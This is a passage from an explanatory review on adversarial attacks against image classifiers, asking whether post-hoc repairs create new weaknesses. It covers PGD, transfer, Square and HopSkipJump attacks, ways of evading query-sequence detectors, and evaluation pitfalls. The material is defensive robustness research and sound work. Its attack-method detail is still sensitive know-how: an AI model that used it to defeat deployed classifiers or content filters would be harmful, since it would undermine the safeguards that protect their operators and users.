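# Do repairs against one adversarial attack create new weaknesses? Mechanisms, evidence and the design of attack suites

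## Adversarial attacks, later repairs and what counts as a new weakness

An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for inputs that make a trained machine-learning model fail. The best-studied attacks alter an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, until an image classifier mislabels it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates early work on such attacks to 1988 and adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups working independently in 2013 with the gradient-based method that also defeated neural networks.

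Larger models and datasets have reduced attack success only gradually. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured attack success on 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size by 13.4%.

Model owners therefore often face the problem after training, when the model is already in use and a working attack against it exists. The easy response is to add a patch, such as an input filter, an extra layer or noise in the scores. It is hard to establish whether such patches create new weaknesses, because a patch can stop the known attack in several different ways that the usual measurements do not distinguish. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and a smaller amount comes from programs that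 play the board game Go.

### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

A hypothetical classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox. For a photograph of a cat, it computes the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%. An attacker then changes the pixels slightly, and the logits become 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1. The probabilities are now 40%, 49% and 11%, so the classifier predicts "dog", although any person would still see a cat. The changed photograph is an adversarial example, meaning an input close to a correctly labelled original, with the same true label, that the model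 gets wrong.

The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is a numerical limit on how far the attacker may change the input. Its meaning depends on the distance measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three common measures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed.

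Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every value in an image by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard that uses this as the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The leaderboard also has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, and changing each of them by the full 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret without a norm and a budget.

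Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the attack budget. Croce and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for single-layer networks, so testers run attacks and count the inputs on which every attack failed. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which adding a better attack can lower but not raise. RobustBench therefore relies on AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each one works on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

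Attack success rate and robust accuracy don't always add up to 100%, because they can have different denominators. Suppose the cat, dog and fox classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and an attack that accepts any wrong answer then makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 45%. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) divide by the 90 photographs labelled correctly before the attack, so the success rate is 50%. For an attack that must produce one chosen class, they divide by all 100, so reaching that class on 20 photographs gives 20%. Success rates from papers that use different denominators are not directly comparable.

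Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, from its full weights to only the labels it returns. They also differ in the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong answer or a specific one.

### Repairs to a model that already exists

A post-hoc repair is a change made to an already trained model, or to the system around it, to stop a known attack. An early survey, Akhtar and Mian's *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), divides defences into modified inputs or training, modified networks, and external add-ons that leave the original network intact. For repairs, it is more useful to divide them slightly differently, by where the change is made.

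Some defences put a preprocessor $g$ in front of the classifier $f$, so that the system computes $f(g(x))$. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that many defences have this form, with a $g$ that changes ordinary images very little. A typical example is a denoiser meant to remove the attacker's perturbation. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies the same idea to large pre-trained models, training a preprocessor and leaving the model almost unchanged.

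Some repairs change the model's internal computation. *MeanSparse* (2024) inserts an operator before every activation function of a trained network. The operator blocks variation in a feature within a chosen number of standard deviations of its mean, so small changes in that range don't affect later layers. Other internal repairs adjust the network's parameters or intermediate values for each input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines several of these, along with repairs that clean the input.

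*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defense applied at the output, which multiplies all the logits by a random factor before the system reports its probabilities. If the factor is 3, the cat photograph's 66% becomes 95%. The classes stay in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change, but the altered scores mislead an attacker who uses them to guide the attack. Dashtbani and colleagues state that the method does nothing against an attacker who uses only the labels.

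The most drastic repair replaces a network's backbone or the whole classifier with a different pretrained one. The backbone is the large part of the network that turns pixels into features for the final layers to classify.

The standard way to retrain a model against attacks is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Dashtbani and colleagues give the extra computation and the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs as reasons for avoiding it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Against ordinary models of the same or a related architecture, the average loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs under the ℓ∞ budgets was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. Bunzel had an exact architectural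 match for only about half of the models, and on exact matches alone the CIFAR-100 loss was 13.96 points.

The third obstacle is access to data. Many teams build on an encoder, a feature-extracting network that another organisation trained and released. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) explains that these teams have the released weights and control everything they add on top, but had no say in the original training and do not know what data it used. They therefore cannot repeat that training with adversarial examples mixed in.

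However, repairs can slow a model down. The nine test-time defences in the study by Croce and colleagues multiplied the time needed to classify an image by between 2 and 518. Owners can also combine adversarial training with a later repair. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, is an adversarially trained network with the MeanSparse operator added afterwards. Retraining appears later as a comparison because the owner could have done it instead.

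### Removed, surviving and new weaknesses

Suppose a known attack on a road-sign classifier no longer works after a repair. Three things could have happened, and a hypothetical example of each shows how much they differ.

A repair may remove the weakness. Suppose a classifier has learned to rely on a fine checkerboard texture, and an attack works by adding that texture faintly to stop signs. Engineers then delete the one feature that responded to the texture. Afterwards, no change within the perturbation budget, by any method, makes the classifier mislabel those stop signs.

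A weakness may survive a repair that stops the attack used to find it. Suppose an attack makes tiny trial changes to an image and follows their effect on the classifier. Engineers respond by rounding the pixel values before the classifier receives them. The attack can no longer get started, because rounding erases the trial changes. But the repaired system still classifies the stop sign images that the attacker altered before the repair as "yield".

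A repair may instead create a new failure. Suppose engineers add a denoiser that removes a checkerboard perturbation but also thickens faint diagonal scratches into bold strokes. The repaired system now reads a lightly scratched 30 sign as 80, whereas the original classifier read it correctly and no perturbation within the attack budget could change that.

A fall in the old attack's success rate is compatible with all of these. The rate measures how often one search procedure succeeds against one model, so it drops either because there are fewer adversarial examples to find or because the procedure has become worse at finding them. It gives no information about images on which the procedure never succeeded. The table gives invented figures for three repairs, each tested on 100 images that the model classifies correctly without an attack.

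| Effect of the repair | Images the old attack breaks, before → after | Images that some allowed change breaks, before → after | Newly breakable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the weakness | 90 → 5 | 90 → 5 | 0 |
| Leaves it in place but out of the attack's reach | 90 → 5 | 90 → 90 | 0 |
| Removes most of it and creates new failures | 90 → 5 | 90 → 15 | 10 |

The second column alone shows the same success three times. The last row also shows that a repair can create weaknesses and still be worth having. True robust accuracy rises from 10% to 85%, even though all ten images that used to be safe are now breakable.

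Defensive distillation is the best-known real example of a weakness surviving a repair. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, so it is closer to retraining than to a patch, but the same lesson about evidence applies. In early tests, it reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation had made the inputs to the softmax so large that the standard attack failed. They scaled those inputs back down, made two other minor changes to the attack, and obtained the wrong class of their choice on 96.4% of handwritten digits. Their later, stronger attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with and without distillation.

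For new weaknesses there is a formal definition. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call them robustness negative flips and count them image by image:

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_m b_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of test images. For every image, the tester prepares a separate attack against each model. For image $j$, $a_j$ is 1 if the old model still gives the true label under the attack against it, and 0 otherwise; $b_j$ is 1 if the new model gives a wrong label under the attack against it, and 0 otherwise. An image therefore counts only if the attack on the old model failed and the attack on the new model succeeded.

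Angioni and colleagues compared seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers by replacing each with each of the others. Even when the replacement was the more robust model, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became newly breakable. In one swap, the share of images that the attack broke fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.30% of the images were negative flips, meaning that the attack broke them only on the new model. On the 2,000 test images, that means 126 new failures and 144 old ones that disappeared, and the average shows only the difference of 18. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends comparing attack success example by example and not only as an average over the dataset.

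The problem with this definition is the word "failed", because an image that withstood every attack tried on the old model may still have been vulnerable to another. Angioni and colleagues used one good method, with 50 steps per image, so some of the 126 may be old weaknesses that it missed. Distinguishing these from new weaknesses requires running several attacks on both versions of the model.

If average robust accuracy really falls after a repair, some images must have become newly breakable, though a steady or rising average doesn't rule this out. Croce and colleagues found a fall in four of their nine test-time defences, all four built on models that were already robust. In the worst case, the original paper had reported 52.65% robust accuracy, but the retest gave 43.8%, compared with 49.3% for the same model without the repair. If the 49.3%, which is an upper bound, is close to the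 truth, at least 5.5 images in every hundred had become breakable.

Whether a weakness counts as new can also depend on the attacker's distortion budget. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) put an autoencoder, a network trained to restore clean images, in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. This cut the error on ready-made adversarial digits from 100% to 2.6%. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as one network, the average distortion needed to fool it was 0.038, down from 0.095 for the classifier alone. They suggest that the autoencoder has more blind spots for the classification task because it was trained without information about that task. If the threshold for one digit fell from 0.095 to 0.038, a failure at a budget of 0.05 would be new, since the original classifier would have classified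 the digit correctly. At a budget of 0.10, both versions would fail, so the weakness would not be new.

Nothing above accounts for how much effort an attack takes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that defences optimised toward similar behaviour can share their remaining weak points, so that adversarial examples made on one work on the others without any queries to the target. Such a repair might leave the same images vulnerable as before but let an attacker prepare the adversarial versions on someone else's model. The definition above would count this as a surviving weakness, not a new one, even though it leaves the model's owner worse off.

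## What the attacker can see: from full access to labels only

An attacker who has downloaded a classifier's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. Someone who uses the same classifier through a website may get back only a label, such as "cat". Each level of access permits different search methods, and each method relies on a different part of the system. A repair that interferes with that part stops the method even if it removes no adversarial examples.

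### White-box attacks follow the gradient

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. The gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase that loss.

The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both attack and training, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, each step is

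$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the true label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. Taking the sign means that every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and remains at 128 from then on.

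PGD can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, so testers restart it from random points within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times per image for a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

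PGD runs on the attacker's own machine without querying anyone else's system, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass. However, it needs an informative gradient through every component between the pixels and the answer. If a component rounds its values, or an output is so extreme that the gradient vanishes numerically, PGD has no direction to follow (gradient masking) and the adversarial examples do not change.

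### Transfer attacks use a substitute model

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model and attack that. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two versions of this approach. In the "pure" version, the attacker trains the substitute on the target's training images and their true labels. In the adaptive version, the attacker sends those images to the target and trains the substitute on the target's answers instead of the true labels, so that it imitates the target's mistakes too. In both versions, the attacker then runs PGD or another white-box method on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

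The adaptive version starts by labelling all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which takes 50,000 queries. After that, each adversarial image needs only the one query that delivers it.

Masked gradients in the target don't stop a transfer attack, because the attacker never computes them. The attack works when the target and the substitute fail on the same altered images. A repair can therefore defeat transfer just by making the target unlike the substitutes that attackers tend to use. One early defence trained networks on adversarial examples prepared on several other models. It held off transfer attacks, but attacks that queried the model directly later broke it, as Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) recount in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

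### Score-based attacks measure small changes in the output

Many services return probabilities along with the label. The attacker can then track the margin $f(x)$, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. For the cat photograph with 66% for "cat" and 24% for "dog", the margin is 0.42, and the attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero.

One family of attacks uses these numbers to estimate the gradient it cannot compute. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the common finite-difference estimator:

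$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

The attacker draws $m$ random directions $u_i$, takes a small trial step of size $\mu$ along each, and records the change in the margin. Suppose a step of 0.01 along one direction lowers the cat's margin from 0.420 to 0.418. That direction gets a weight of −0.2 in the average, and because the attacker moves against the estimate, the image moves along that direction. Each update takes $m+1$ queries. If the service rounded its scores so that both margins came out as 0.42, the weight would be zero and the query would be wasted.

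Square Attack does without a gradient altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full budget in every colour channel. The algorithm then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it to one end of the budget or the other, and sends the resulting image $x'$ to the model. One comparison decides what happens next:

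$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } f(x') < f(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, they start about 50 pixels wide, and their area halves after 10, 50 and 200 queries, then at longer intervals.

This crude procedure needs relatively few queries. On three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 31 to 197 queries for a successful attack, and failed on at most 0.3% of images. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, needed an average of 394 to 957.

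Square Attack uses only whether the margin fell, not by how much, so coarse scores weaken it less than they weaken attacks that estimate a gradient. It fails if the reported margin rises when the true margin falls, because it then keeps the wrong squares. Withholding the scores stops both kinds of attack. But if a repair changes only the scores and never the predicted label, every adversarial example still works.

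### Decision-based attacks walk along the boundary

An attacker who sees only labels usually sees no change after a small trial step, since "cat" stays "cat". At the decision boundary, though, a tiny step can change the label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this fact as the basis of its method.

The untargeted attack begins with a heavily distorted picture, the cat blended with enough random noise that the model gets it wrong. A binary search between this picture and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary. From there, the attacker tries $B$ small random steps $u_b$ of size $\delta$ and averages the results:

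$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 if the model's label is wrong and −1 if it is still right, so the average points away from the region labelled "cat". The attacker jumps in that direction, halving the jump until the label is wrong, and then runs another binary search back towards the original photograph. Each round tends to end closer to the original than the last. The first round uses 100 trial steps, and later rounds use more.

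Without the scores, the attack needs many more queries. Against an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the median ℓ∞ distance was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. Square Attack, which uses the scores, got within 0.05 on a network of the same design with 73 queries on average. By this rough comparison, a typical attack needed more than ten times as many queries without the scores. The attack is faster on CIFAR-10, where the images are smaller, and about 70% of the adversarial images came within 8/255 after 1,000 queries.

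HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted labels, so hiding gradients or altering scores does not affect it. Chen and colleagues tested it against defensive distillation, which had stopped the standard gradient attacks. On handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000.

The attack needs many consistent answers near the boundary. Chen and colleagues suggest that limiting queries near the boundary, or inserting an "unknown" class between the ordinary ones, might stop it.

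Researchers disagree about whether randomness stops query-only attacks. Mahmood and colleagues left these attacks out of their study, reasoning that even slight random noise may stop them. But Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels many random points around the image and takes a majority vote. The attack's binary search became unstable, so they made it coarser, and the attack then succeeded on 82% of images within 2,000 queries at the same budget. The vote may explain the difference, because it averages out most of the noise and gives the attacker fairly repeatable labels. A model that adds fresh noise and answers once would be harder to probe, but it would not necessarily have fewer adversarial examples.

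### Why a white-box attack can lose to a black-box one

In principle, the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, because an attacker who has the weights can run the model locally, look only at its scores or labels, and carry out any query attack without a query limit. Cryptographers use the same reasoning when they infer that a system secure against a better-informed attacker is also secure against a less-informed one.

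Mahmood and colleagues warn that this rule does not carry over to tests of classifiers. The rule concerns the best attack possible at a given level of access, whereas a test runs one algorithm. PGD uses the gradient and ignores everything else that full access offers, so a poor gradient can make it weaker than an attack that needs no gradient.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how large the difference can be. The table gives the robust accuracy of three handwritten-digit networks under each attack. The first network was adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks but tested here against an ℓ2 attack. The other two used defences that constrain the logits during training.

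| Network | Budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | ℓ2, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 restarts) | 2.4% |
| Clean Logit Pairing | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 restarts) | 6.1% |
| Logit Squeezing | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 restarts) | 2.6% |

A tester who ran PGD once would have credited all three networks with more than 60% robust accuracy. The restarts on the two logit defences show that a white-box attacker could find the adversarial examples, but a single run rarely found them.

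Not every black-box attack solves this problem. SignHunter, another score-based attack, left the first network's robust accuracy at 94.9%. It searches only a small set of extreme perturbations, which suits ℓ∞ budgets but not ℓ2 ones.

When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the first network under the ℓ∞ budget it was trained for, the gap disappeared. The best white-box result was 88.13% and Square Attack's was 88.25%. The results therefore fit Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD in the setting where they proposed it, but not in the other settings tested.

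### Nine defences against an attacker with a substitute

Most defence papers up to 2020 reported white-box tests and only weak black-box tests, if any. Mahmood and colleagues therefore attacked nine recent defences by adaptive transfer, using the same basic network where possible. The attacker could query the defended model for labels and held 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the original training data. The attacker generated the adversarial images from a substitute, a small network with four convolutional layers, using six white-box methods, each in an untargeted and a targeted form. For each defence, Mahmood and colleagues reported the gain, which is the defended model's accuracy on its adversarial images minus an undefended network's accuracy under the same kind of attack.

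In the result tables of the final version of *Beware the Black-Box*, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under each of the twelve attacks when the attacker had all the training data. The figures below, from the same tables, are for the untargeted momentum attack, a variant of PGD that was the most effective attack on the undefended network. They are in percentage points, except those for the undefended network, which are accuracies. For the two defences that came in several versions, the table shows the version that did best against the attacker with all the data.

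| Defence | Change in clean accuracy | Gain, attacker has 1% of data | Gain, 25% | Gain, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones | −17.1 | +20.0 | +37.4 | +66.7 |
| The Odds are Odd | −21.4 | +10.4 | +16.1 | +31.9 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms | −17.7 | −6.0 | −7.2 | +18.4 |
| Feature Distillation | −21.5 | −3.6 | −14.6 | +13.8 |
| ComDefend | −4.3 | +10.9 | +7.8 | +8.4 |
| Distribution Classifier | −9.6 | +0.7 | −11.2 | −1.0 |
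| Error Correcting Codes | −3.7 | +14.0 | −18.3 | −3.0 |
| Ensemble Diversity | +1.5 | −6.2 | −18.5 | −11.2 |
| k-Winner-Take-All | −5.3 | −1.8 | −25.8 | −12.4 |
| *Undefended network* | *92.8%* | *79.3%* | *59.7%* | *25.9%* |

Both exceptions reject some inputs. Buffer Zones runs several classifiers, each behind its own secret image transformation, and flags the input as adversarial unless they all agree. The Odds are Odd adds noise to copies of the input and applies a statistical test to the logits. A flagged image carries no class label, so the attacker can't use it to train the substitute, and part of the gain comes from this loss of training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, seven of the nine again stayed below 25 points, but the exceptions were Buffer Zones and Barrage of Random Transforms.

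The negative figures in the table mean that a defended network did worse under attack than the undefended one. This happened with each of the last four defences, by 11 to 26 points, when the attacker had between 25% and 75% of the data. Lower accuracy on ordinary images explains only part of the difference. Ensemble Diversity, which trains several networks to disagree in their second choices, classified ordinary images slightly better than the undefended network but still did worse under attack. Mahmood and colleagues say they have no adequate explanation.

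These are probably existing weaknesses that the defences left in place and made easier to attack through a substitute model, since a white-box attack can usually break an undefended network on nearly every image.

The Distribution Classifier, an add-on defense, randomly transforms the input several times and puts a newly trained classifier after the softmax, but leaves the convolutional layers nearly unchanged. Mahmood and colleagues think it performed much like the undefended network because those layers changed so little.

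### Black-box attacks on the most robust models

The order of attack strength looks very different on models whose robustness has held up. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested fourteen black-box attacks on nine ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images, Square Attack on 16.05%, and none of the pure transfer attacks on more than 3%. On Swin-L, the top model, the figures were 25.98%, 8.65% and at most 1.14%.

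AutoAttack includes Square Attack as one of its four attacks, so it should never do worse than Square Attack alone. The size of the gap between them is informative because, when gradients are reliable, gradient-based attacks find many adversarial examples that a few thousand queries miss.

The model in second place on the leaderboard combines a robust network with an ordinary one to regain accuracy on clean images. Against seven of the attacks, it did worse than models with plain adversarial training that rank far below it. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, because the attackers' substitutes were ordinary networks too. An owner could add such a network to a finished model and be able to tell little from the AutoAttack score about how it had changed the model's vulnerability to transfer attacks.

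The choice of substitute also affects how secure a robust model appears. BASES, an attack that combines several substitutes and adjusts the weight given to each according to the target's answers, succeeded on 1.26% of images against a robust Swin-L when the substitutes were ordinary networks, and on 12.55% when they were robust. Against an undefended target, robust substitutes instead lowered success rates by 35 percentage points on average. A tester who uses the same ordinary substitute before and after a repair may therefore record a steep drop in the success of transfer attacks, when a better-matched substitute would show a smaller one.

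### Detectors that watch the sequence of queries

Query attacks submit hundreds or thousands of similar images. Some defences store past queries and flag any new one that looks like a variation of an earlier one. These defences don't change the classifier, so they don't protect against an attacker who has the weights or who submits an image already crafted on a substitute model.

The papers introducing three recent detectors had reported that an advanced attack, designed to adapt to such systems, never succeeded against them. Ali and colleagues retested all three. The first, GWAD, had not been tested against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05, the standard Square Attack succeeded against it on more than 99% of images and set off almost no alarms. Against the second, QPA, the ℓ2 version of Square Attack succeeded on 1% of images and the ℓ∞ version on 32.5%.

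AdvQDet, the third, was much harder to beat. Square Attack succeeded on only 4.5% of images, all of which fooled the classifier on the first query, before there was any sequence to detect. Ali and colleagues then designed an attack for this kind of detector. Its success rate was 39% at AdvQDet's original budget of 0.05 after nine restarts, and 75.5% at a budget of 0.09 after 21 restarts. Randomly cropping and resizing the input before classification reduced the latter rate to 49%.

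AdvQDet is a repair that can also cause errors when no attacker is present. When it raises an alarm, it returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier query. If that query showed something else, an honest user gets the wrong label. Ali and colleagues measured how often an image of one traffic sign set off an alarm because of an image of a different sign. For the 80 speed limit sign, this happened with 99.5% of 200 images at the looser of two alarm thresholds and with 72.6% at the stricter one. A wrong label returned this way is a new error if the classifier alone would have read the sign correctly.

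The original evaluation of AdvQDet did not measure false alarms. Ali and colleagues recommend that future tests of such detectors measure them, and also include ℓ∞ attacks, repeated restarts, several perturbation budgets and an attack designed for the detector being tested.

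## What the attacker wants: any wrong answer or a chosen class

An attacker who wants to get a banned photograph past a content filter may not care what the filter mistakes it for, while one who wants a car to speed up at a stop sign needs a particular mistake. The two may have the same access to the model, but a test built around one goal can give a badly wrong estimate of how well the model withstands attacks with the other.

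### Success conditions and margins

An untargeted attack on an image with true label $y$ succeeds when the model gives any other label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives one wrong label $t$, chosen in advance. Dashtbani and colleagues write each goal as a margin that the attacker tries to push down. In terms of the logits $z$, the margins are

$$M_{\text{any}} = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k \qquad\qquad M_{t} = \max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t$$

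The attack succeeds once the value falls below zero, as with the margin that score-based attacks track. The cat photograph from earlier had logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, so the untargeted margin and the margin for the target "dog" were both 1.0, and the margin for "fox" was 1.9. After the attack, the logits were 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1. The first two margins fell to −0.2, but the margin for "fox" fell only to 1.5. The model now misclassifies the photograph, but the attack has failed if the target was "fox".

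Under a targeted attack, a model can give the right label, the attacker's chosen label or some other wrong label. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how often the attacker got the chosen class, and a model can be nearly always wrong even when the attack's success rate is low.

### Why robustness to random targets is the weaker claim

Because every wrong answer is a specific class, an untargeted adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget exactly when a targeted one exists for at least one wrong class. A model that withstands untargeted attacks must therefore withstand targeted attacks towards every wrong class. A test with one random target per image checks only one of those classes.

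Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, point out that an attack that can produce a chosen class is stronger than one that can only produce errors, whereas a defence that holds only against targeted attacks is weaker than one that holds against untargeted attacks.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes labels 900 test images correctly, and an attacker can reach exactly one wrong class for each image within the budget. A tester picks one of the nine wrong classes at random for each image and runs an attack that always succeeds if that class is reachable. The tester picks the reachable class one time in nine, so the attack breaks about 100 images, or 11%, and the model seems to withstand attack on the other 89%. Trying all nine wrong classes would break every image. With 1,000 classes and only one wrong class reachable,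 a random target would succeed on about 0.1% of images.

Real classifiers are usually less extreme, because a slightly larger budget brings more classes within reach. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the perturbations that targeted and untargeted attacks needed to succeed on 90% of images. They used three image collections at four resolutions and the most robust model they had for each. After conversion to Euclidean distance, the change needed to reach a chosen class was 1.5 to 2 times as large as for an untargeted attack when averaged over the targets, and 1.7 to 2.5 times as large for the hardest target. They found no pair of classes for which the targeted attack was practically impossible. Whether a class counts as reachable depends heavily on the budget, and random targets are most misleading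 at budgets where an untargeted attack only just succeeds.

Attackers with a limited number of queries also succeed much less often when they pick the target class at random. On an ordinary ImageNet network, Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found that random targets cut the success rate of SimBA, a score-based attack, from 43% to 14%, and that of a version of Square Attack from 81% to 53%.

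### A separate attack for each wrong class

One untargeted search is often not enough, even though an untargeted attack can succeed whenever some targeted attack can. An attack that minimises $M_{\text{any}}$ always moves towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, so it can use all its steps on a class that it will never reach.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain the problem with an input that consists of a single number. Suppose the attacker may shift that number by $\delta$, anywhere from −1 to 1, and that the logits change as follows (the figures are invented):

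$$z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = -0.5 + 0.4\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_{\text{fox}} - z_{\text{cat}} = -0.5 - 0.8\,\delta$$

For positive shifts, "dog" is the closest competitor. A search that starts there follows "dog" up to $\delta = 1$ and gets stuck, with "dog" still 0.1 behind "cat". A search that starts from a negative shift follows "fox" down to $\delta = -1$, where "fox" leads "cat" by 0.3. Each random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and two starts have a 75% chance. Two targeted searches, one for "dog" and one for "fox", are certain to find the error.

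Gowal and colleagues turned this into an untargeted attack called MultiTargeted. It runs PGD at least once for each wrong class $t$, each time increasing $z_t - z_y$, and succeeds if any run produces a wrong answer. They prove that if the logits are linear in the input throughout the perturbation budget, one run per wrong class always finds the best possible attack.

They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, MultiTargeted always found one, while ordinary PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was.

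A repair that closes off most of the wrong classes but leaves one open makes the remaining adversarial examples harder for an ordinary attack to find, so the measured improvement will be too large. Gowal and colleagues may have seen this on ImageNet when they compared two adversarially trained networks, one with extra "denoise" blocks between its layers and one without. The network with the blocks looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. The blocks' designers had shown an advantage against attacks aimed at randomly chosen classes, and Gowal and colleagues suggest this was because the network had fewer wrong classes that an attack could reach from each image.

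The differences were modest on smaller networks. The table shows robust accuracy after both attacks took the same number of gradient steps, with ordinary PGD tuned to perform as well as possible.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
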